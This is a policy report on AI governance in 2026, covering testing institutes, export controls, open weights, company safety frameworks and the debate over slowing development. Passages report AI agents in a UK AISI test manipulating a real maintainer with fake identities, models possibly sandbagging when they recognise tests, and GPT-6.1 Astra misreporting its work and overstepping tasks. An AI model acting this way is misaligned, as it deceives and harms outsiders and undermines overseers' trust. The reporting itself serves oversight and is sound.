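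On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill that would create a single independent oversight body. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee points out that UK AISI has no statutory power and that British regulators can neither test an AI system before release nor stop a dangerous one. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, explain that the new body could test systems before they went on sale and withdraw risky ones. They doubt that one regulator could understand every industry that uses AI. That worry is reasonable for hospitals and law firms but weaker for frontier models, because the specialists already work for the government.

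The governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised in October 2026 to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to "look to law alone". He compared the present with the early nineteenth century, when laws protecting children in factories achieved little until Parliament created inspectors in 1833. The comparison also counts against his government's approach, because the factory inspectors had legal powers to enter a mill, whereas UK AISI has the expertise but must be invited.

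On 29 November UK AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about companies using AI to build their next models. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, quotes the institute as finding evidence that this practice is speeding up development, though how far it will go is "highly uncertain". On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles he wants other countries to accept, including prompt incident reporting and independent checks on developers. At home, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, but announced no AI bill.

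The government intends to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services such as hospitals and power companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill mainly concerns potential targets of attacks, rather than developers whose models might carry them out. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes that Parliament is also considering an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. This is a private member's bill, which rarely becomes law without the government's support.

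### CAISI, China's testers and the international network

The American institute has a similar job, but Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's. The article also gives the institute's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, although most people still call it CAISI.

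CAISI signed new testing agreements with developers in May 2026 and has completed more than 40 evaluations. That total can't be compared directly with UK AISI's 30 or so models, because one evaluation might be a single set of questions and another might take months. CAISI's main advantage is that it can work in classified settings, where testers can use secret knowledge of weapons or of foreign hackers' methods. It is also close to the companies, most of which would find it harder to refuse the US government than the British one.

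Congress has never given CAISI a permanent legal basis, so a president can rename it, change its priorities or close it without a vote. Companies take part voluntarily. Under President Trump's June order, the National Security Agency, not CAISI, runs the classified hacking tests, and the administration has kept the testing framework secret.

China has no single equivalent of UK AISI. Its internet regulator mostly checks chatbots for prohibited content, while state-backed bodies such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory do more of the work on hacking, biology and loss of control. Since February 2025, several of these bodies have belonged to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in talks with foreign institutes. The association coordinates existing organisations and isn't a large laboratory like UK AISI.

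Foreign institutes can also examine Chinese models. In July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which measured in part whether the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a chart comparing Kimi K3 with other models on the same tasks, so governments could judge its hacking ability without relying on Moonshot's account.

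An international network has linked such institutes since November 2024. Its founding members included Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In late 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from the network's name and chose Britain to coordinate it. They run joint tests partly to find out whether institutes working in different languages get the same results. Consistent results matter because a developer can easily dismiss a bad score if another institute has measured the same ability differently. The network can't require developers to take part, and each member decides what to do with the results.

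### What a test can and cannot show

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do at least that much under those conditions, but testers learn much less when a model fails. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a certain attack on each independent attempt. Ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and the testers may conclude that the model lacks the ability. An attacker who can afford 100 attempts has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 100 attempts would come to less than $17,000.

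Testers can also miss an ability because they haven't found the right way to draw it out. CAISI first thought the flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers. Its experts later combined them with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. A company may eventually sell a more capable model than the one it submitted. After the April test, UK AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better and solved both of the simulated networks the institute was then using.

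A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly at a dangerous task or behave more carefully than it would with real people. Testers can make a test more realistic to avoid this, but realism has its own dangers, as UK AISI discovered. The institute had given models access to the live internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that staff then reviewed 122 runs of one hacking challenge and found ten in which an agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission.

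The institute listed 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, Mythos 5 invented several online identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer didn't accept it, and the institute found no evidence of harm. The institute published an account within a week and conceded that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Although it has some of the world's best testers, it made much the same kind of mistake as OpenAI had earlier that month.

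The incident also produced useful evidence of how the models behave when they can reach real people. Newer models behaved better in testing, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised that they were being tested. If they did recognise the test, the improvement might disappear once customers started using them. UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which protected outsiders but made the setting more artificial. This matters less than it would in a test of good behaviour, because Zero Energy tested ability and the models passed.

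Tests of single models also provide little information about dangers that come from many people using AI at once, such as mass job loss or banks relying on the same model.

### Acting on a bad result

If UK AISI finds that a model is dangerous, it can tell the developer, brief ministers and, where its agreement with the developer allows, publish the result. Developers have good reason to respond because they don't want their product to cause a disaster or a scandal. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards against hacking and makes customers pass extra checks before they get broader access, but British officials could not have required these measures. The public learned of the Zero Energy result about two weeks after the model went on sale.

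Test results can still help people defend themselves. After the December test, the NCSC told organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It advised them to repair software flaws within hours instead of days and to take old systems offline if they can't monitor or update them. Organisations can take these steps without an AI developer's consent, and the steps help whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or none. A warning would help much less against a model that could help someone make a new pathogen, because people can't be protected from a new disease as quickly as software can be repaired.

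Unlike the EU and China, Britain has no legal power to keep a dangerous model or chatbot off the market. It could pass a narrow law that required developers to submit frontier models for testing before selling them in Britain and let ministers delay a sale for a few weeks after a serious finding. Companies might share less with UK AISI informally, and some might release models late in Britain or not at all. That would be a loss, though probably a smaller one than having no recourse when a developer declines testing. Such a law still couldn't stop an American company from training a model or using it internally. If the US government barred foreigners from a model, as it did in June, the developer could comply by keeping the model off the British market, and UK AISI would have nothing to test.

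## Limits on who may obtain chips and models

A government that can't inspect a foreign developer may be able to control the chips the developer needs or the models that others get from it. This is a form of non-proliferation, which means preventing a dangerous technology from spreading to more countries or groups. The term comes from nuclear policy, where a 1968 treaty commits countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies the idea to AI, mainly to keep terrorists and other rogue groups from obtaining what they would need for a catastrophic attack. The United States and China could both want that, but a state can also use the same controls to stay ahead of a rival.

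### Chips, weights and access

Chips are the easiest of the three to control because they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Officials can count them and stop them at a border, though a customer in Shanghai can still use a chip in Malaysia remotely.

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can cut off anyone who uses the model through a website or cloud service. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic understood that officials were worried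 about a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It switched off both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can take down the download page, but people who already have the file can keep it and pass on copies. A government could make possession illegal, but it would have to find every copy, including those abroad. The file is also easy to copy. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Chip controls still help a little, because running even one copy of this model at full speed takes at least 15 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each.

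### American chip controls since October 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, began requiring licences to send the most advanced AI chips to China. A year later it extended the requirement to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" based in China. BIS didn't say whether that included renting out a chip's computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers.

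In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips and restricted exports of the weights of some closed models. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Trump then loosened the controls on China, agreeing in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese buyers. A rule the next month gave the US government 25% of the revenue. According to Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, Nvidia and its rival AMD applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and officials approved nearly 880,000. None had shipped by May (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). China was also reluctant to let the chips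 in. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Beijing had approved limited deliveries while Chinese-made chips were taking over the market. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

Under the current rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies from China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The rule therefore covers data centres much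 smaller than those a leading developer would use to train a new model.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the other main changes. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence unless the recipient is an American company. Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt. BIS also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

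The new rule may be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power fell outside its rules. The agency had also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it this authority. BIS now maintains that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023.

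Congress may soon go further. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The bills, which are not yet law, would block sales of Blackwell chips (a generation ahead of the H200) to China for at least 18 months, require a way to track exported chips, and restrict sales of chip-making equipment.

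### China's Announcement 48

China took a similar step on 16 October 2026, when its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the export-control catalogue. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) lists 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. According to JT&N, the draft would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17.

The proposed bans would cover software that writes malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, and AI agents used in defence or core government systems. The licences would cover the core technology of the largest or highest-ranked models, including their weights and source code, along with AI chip designs and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips. Akin's list also includes software for translating China's minority languages, which concerns state security more than catastrophic risk.

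For a large model, a lot depends on how the company takes it abroad.

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app or website | No control |
| Runs the model on its own servers abroad | Counts as an export, but may get an automatic licence |
| Gives the weights to a foreign company | Needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights | No control on weights already public; a new release may get an automatic licence |

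The rules are least settled for new open releases. ChinaTalk notes that the official registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing weights. It also says developers have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final.

One part of the announcement is already binding. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they sell any of the 40 technologies abroad, license them for use abroad or let a foreigner take control of them, even if the deal was already under way. Registration only notifies the government of a deal and is not a licence. ChinaTalk connects the requirement on foreign control to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed.

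The consultation closed on 15 November, but final rules don't seem to have followed. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

### The case for and against open weights

Supporters of open weights argue first that outsiders can inspect them. A researcher can study how the model works internally and repeat a test on exactly the same version without the developer's permission. Open weights also help cyber defenders, as they helped Hugging Face investigate July's break-in.

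Open weights also make customers less dependent on a few companies. A hospital with its own copy of a model would have kept it in June, when Anthropic's customers lost theirs. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that because any company with servers can offer an open model, competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. Some American businesses already use Chinese open models. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Airbnb's customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Some American officials fear swapping dependence on a few companies for dependence on China.

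The main argument against open weights is that users can remove the safeguards. They can retrain the model on examples of the behaviour its developer tried to prevent, and filters on the developer's servers cannot stop them. Some models' safeguards are also easy to bypass with prompts alone. The Manhattan Institute reports that independent testers found this far easier with Chinese open models than with American ones.

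Two experiments from 2025 help to show how dangerous retraining can make an open model. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of other open models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts relevant to biological threats from the data before training a model. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts, although it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

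The first result supports publishing a model that adds little to what is already available. It applies less to today's open models, which are much stronger and not far behind the best closed ones. Filtering the training data looks promising for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is fairly specialised. It will probably work less well for hacking, because a model that is good at ordinary programming has already learned much of what hacking requires.

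Open weights therefore seem worth having for most models, but the case for them is much weaker when a model gives attackers a new ability. A developer that discovers such an ability a week after release can fix a closed model but can only warn people about an open one.

### American, Chinese and European policy on open models

The Trump administration mostly encourages American open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported in August that the administration's testing framework leaves them out of the voluntary review before release. Xinhua adds that officials may review them later if their abilities increase sharply. The exemption is odd because a review before release matters most when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. The best defence of it is that American open models have been less capable than the leading closed ones.

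The administration is less relaxed about Chinese open models, but it hasn't banned them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes bans on government purchases and efforts to stop Chinese developers from training on American models' answers. In November officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which might embarrass some into stopping.

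China's government has benefited from open models because Chinese developers have gained users and trust abroad by releasing them. The draft catalogue largely protects this strategy. It would give officials more control over private transfers of a large model's technology but still let published weights spread freely.

The EU distinguishes most sharply between models by how dangerous they are, since its paperwork exemption for open-source models does not cover those that pose systemic risk. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, models whose licences forbid commercial use do not qualify for the exemption either. The Commission could ask a developer to withdraw a dangerous open model, but that would only stop new downloads from the developer.

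### Protection from danger, or protection of a lead?

Governments cite both security and competition as reasons for these limits. China's commerce ministry wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times, while experts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) talk about preventing the outflow of core technologies. BIS (2026) presents the November chip rule as a national security measure. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman welcomed the rule as a way to "help protect America’s lead in the AI race".

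How a control works is better evidence of its purpose than what officials say about it. A government that considers a technology dangerous in anyone's hands should be expected to restrict its own companies as well as foreign ones, be unwilling to sell exemptions, and be strictest about irreversible releases.

By these standards, the American chip controls mainly protect a lead. American companies can buy as many chips as they can afford, and the US government was willing to allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. The controls might still make the world safer indirectly, by limiting the number of developers at the frontier or by giving the leaders time to be careful, if they use it. The lead is fairly short, at about seven months by Epoch AI's estimate, even though Chinese developers train with much less computing power. It might have been shorter without the controls,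 but they seem to have held back China's computing power more than its models.

The June order against Anthropic is harder to classify. Officials apparently had a safety reason, since they were responding to a specific weakness in a model's safeguards. But they barred people by nationality, even though an American criminal could have exploited the same weakness.

China's draft combines both aims. Its ban on exporting malicious-code software would plausibly reduce danger, as would the biomedical list's ban on exporting techniques for making pathogens more dangerous. The licence for large models looks more like a way to protect trade secrets, and ChinaTalk also classifies it that way. A company would need permission to give its weights to one foreign bank, but could get automatic permission to give them to everyone, including people who want to misuse them.

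Both governments could show more clearly that they are concerned about danger. Washington could extend its review to American open models, and Beijing could require tests for dangerous abilities before a Chinese company publishes a large open model. Either step would burden the country's own developers and protect foreigners as much as its own citizens.

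## Company safety policies and the argument over slowing development

Export controls may give the leading American developers more time to be careful, but how they use that time is mostly up to them. They have their own rules for holding back a model, and since the summer of 2026 the heads of several companies have argued that the whole industry should slow down.

### How a safety framework works

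In a safety framework, a company names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it, lists the safeguards required once a model crosses that threshold, and says who decides whether those safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI calls its highest threshold for hacking "Critical". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it by finding unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or by planning and carrying out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI must then protect the model during development as well as at release, since someone could steal it, or it could escape, before any customer uses it. A group of safety staff makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

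| Developer | Policy | Thresholds | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Include help with chemical and biological weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research | Stronger safeguards, published risk reports and some outside review |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework of 2025, under revision | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
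| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, third version, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" in weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research | Tighter security for the weights and a documented safety argument before release |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, July 2025 | Yellow and red lines in hacking, biology, loss of control and other areas | Yellow: more protection. Red: possibly stopping development or release |

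Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed that category from its framework in 2025 and now handles it through its usage rules. The Shanghai laboratory, which both builds and studies models, comes closest to an explicit commitment to stop. It tested recent frontier models in 2025 and found that none had crossed a red line.

Anthropic has changed its policy the most. In the first version, from September 2023, it promised to stop training more capable models if the matching safeguards weren't ready. It dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0, in February 2026, because it thought stopping would achieve little while competitors carried on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fifth version in under five months, includes recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

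A company can therefore set the threshold, run the test, judge the result and then change the rule. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. OpenAI had good reason to, since much of the text dated from 2023, and the company said it was making its safeguards tougher. But outsiders have little protection against a revision that weakens safeguards.

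California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. However, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for that law. California may therefore be unable to enforce Anthropic's best-known policy.

### What companies did when a model worried them

In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the Critical level. It suspended work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the slowdown, the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first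 model at the Critical level. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards, because its framework treats a threshold as a reason to add protection, not necessarily to stop.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testing had shown the model to be more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was allowed to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

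The problem with GPT-6.1 was its behaviour, while the formal thresholds mostly concern capabilities. OpenAI's staff seem to have made a sensible decision that the framework alone might not have required. But a company can still use a shelved model internally, which is where July's accident happened. OpenAI addressed this on the same day in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make one as rigorous for AI.

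Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because people might then have too little time to understand one model before it helps build the next. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with help from AI being much of the reason. On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

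Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted better security and alignment and was not reacting to a particular incident. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller-scale research continues.

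Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the resulting delay to dangerous abilities at a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is so short largely because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

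Both assessments can be true, because a six-week delay could noticeably shrink Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and still barely change when someone builds a dangerous system. The delay will be worth more if the staff use it well. For example, making the model's weights impossible to steal would help even if dangerous abilities arrived on the same date.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. The blogger still believes there was some real delay, because the company had already disclosed one of "more than a month" to investors on 26 October, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's products were not delayed in the same way, since it released new models on 9 November. According to the blog, Amodei had described a more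 damaging delay in October, saying that holding back Mythos from February to June probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months.

### A pause, a slower pace, a conditional halt and a ban

People who want to slow AI down often mean different things. In a pause, developers stop some kind of work but intend to resume it. The best-known call for one is an open letter of March 2023, which proposed a six-month stop to training anything more powerful than GPT-4. In a slowdown, work continues but each step takes longer. In a conditional halt, developers stop when their systems reach a certain level of ability, until they can show suitable safeguards. A ban prohibits the work with no planned restart.

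The labels can be misleading. In October 2025 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute called for a "prohibition" on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it, which is a conditional halt, though perhaps a very long one. Anthropic's delay in pre-training is closer to a slowdown than a pause, because the company is still improving its models.

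On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). People could support developing ways to slow down without agreeing on when to use them.

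Amodei went further on 12 September, giving two reasons for slowing development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the July break-in suggested what a more capable group of agents might do. He fears that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, but that today's models are worth studying closely.

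His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, as some banks do with government supervisors. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The White House accord later that month also included outside evaluation.

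On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The principles would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Regulators could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk was unacceptable. They could also impose a conditional halt on models that reached certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later models, and an agency could extend the wait. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

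Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of the waiting period on itself. Lifland's group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to five months. With a 14-day wait, the estimated delays are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a short wait before each new AI model helps build the next would slow development more than delaying a single training run. However, the rule would be hard to enforce. Anthropic exempts safety research from the wait, and for now it decides what counts as safety research.

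OpenAI has proposed its own conditional halt. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes an essay in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggest limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor what a model is doing. One of the measures would be perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Lifland's group objects to relying on such demonstrations now, because nobody knows how to judge them reliably. It would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure.

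Others want to pause AI development. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AIs could take over within six to 12 months and calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland's group wants an immediate pause in AI research and development to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If talks failed because China was determined to race, the group would favor resuming as slowly as possible without losing.

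Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour a pause that every relevant country joined. Such a pause would answer the first objection but not the other two. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei is so confident about safety.

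### How governments and state media replied

Trump rejected the September proposal. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use regulation to benefit themselves. The accusation applies better to expensive audits than to a waiting period that would mainly affect the most advanced developers.

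Congress may be more receptive once Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders support legislation, though the White House may not.

The companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, because American antitrust law, enforced by the FTC and the Justice Department, generally forbids competitors to make agreements that limit output. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason. A company can delay its own model without permission, but a joint slowdown would probably need a new law or a clear assurance from the two agencies.

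The European Commission has put the responsibility on individual companies. Henna Virkkunen has advised them not to sell a system they consider very dangerous. That is a reasonable reply to developers that warn about their own products, but it doesn't address competition between developers or dangerous models that companies use only internally.

Alberto also quotes *Global Times*, which accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei's plan does keep American export controls on China.

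### The race argument, premise by premise

The usual argument against slowing is that a less careful rival would build the most powerful AI first. This depends on four premises:

1. The rival will not slow.
2. The lead matters.
3. The leader would act more safely than the rival.
4. Nobody could check an agreement to slow.

The two governments' public statements support the first premise, since neither has agreed to slow down. But Chinese developers might slow somewhat without choosing to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese developers, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The actual gap is about half that. Chinese developers make up much of the difference by training on American models' answers, buying training materials after prices fall, and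 copying methods that others have shown to work.

If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and the American lead might barely change. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead more but probably not eliminate it. These estimates rest on sparse evidence, and American delays would slow Chinese developers less if they caught up. Still, the estimates are a good reason to doubt that China would gain a full month on the United States for every month American companies delay.

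Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told CBS News that the incentives to pull ahead in AI are very large because of the military advantage (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). A lead of a few months might matter a great deal if the first country to build extremely capable AI could keep that advantage, but it would be worth nothing if that country lost control of the system.

A lead can also give the leader time for safety work, but only if the leader uses it that way. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but the American lead is only about seven months. Lifland's group believes many years are necessary, and so concludes that a slowdown in one country can't be enough. This disagreement probably matters more than the exact size of the lead.

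There is some evidence for the third premise. OpenAI and Anthropic have both held models back, and they publish much more about their tests than most Chinese developers do. ChinaTalk also finds signs that Chinese companies tend to rush new models out. But the best-documented break-ins in 2026 involved the American leaders' own models, so a company can be more careful than its rivals and still not be careful enough. Amodei warns in Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* that if the industry goes too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge", but he also told CBS News that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could.

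The fourth premise is too sweeping. Evaluators who work inside a company can see whether it has started a training run or used a new model too early, if they get enough access. Mowshowitz reports that evaluators have not received everything the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Rival governments would find it harder still to inspect each other. But large data centres are difficult to hide, so a limit on big training runs would be easier to check than a limit on what researchers may study.

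### A payoff table for two developers

A simple game with invented numbers combines the premises. Two developers each choose to slow down or race. If they make the same choice, each gets a benefit of 5. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. The chance of a disaster that hurts both equally is 10% if both slow down, 30% if one races and 40% if both race. The first racer adds more danger than the second because one reckless developer is enough to cause a disaster.

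payoff = benefit − chance of disaster × loss from disaster

The table gives A's payoff for three sizes of loss. B's payoffs mirror them.

| Choices | Loss of 10 | Loss of 20 | Loss of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| A races, B slows | 5 | 2 | −4 |
| A slows, B races | −1 | −4 | −10 |
| Both race | 1 | −3 | −11 |

With a loss of 10, A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 5 instead of 4 if B slows, and 1 instead of −1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although both would get 4 if they both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

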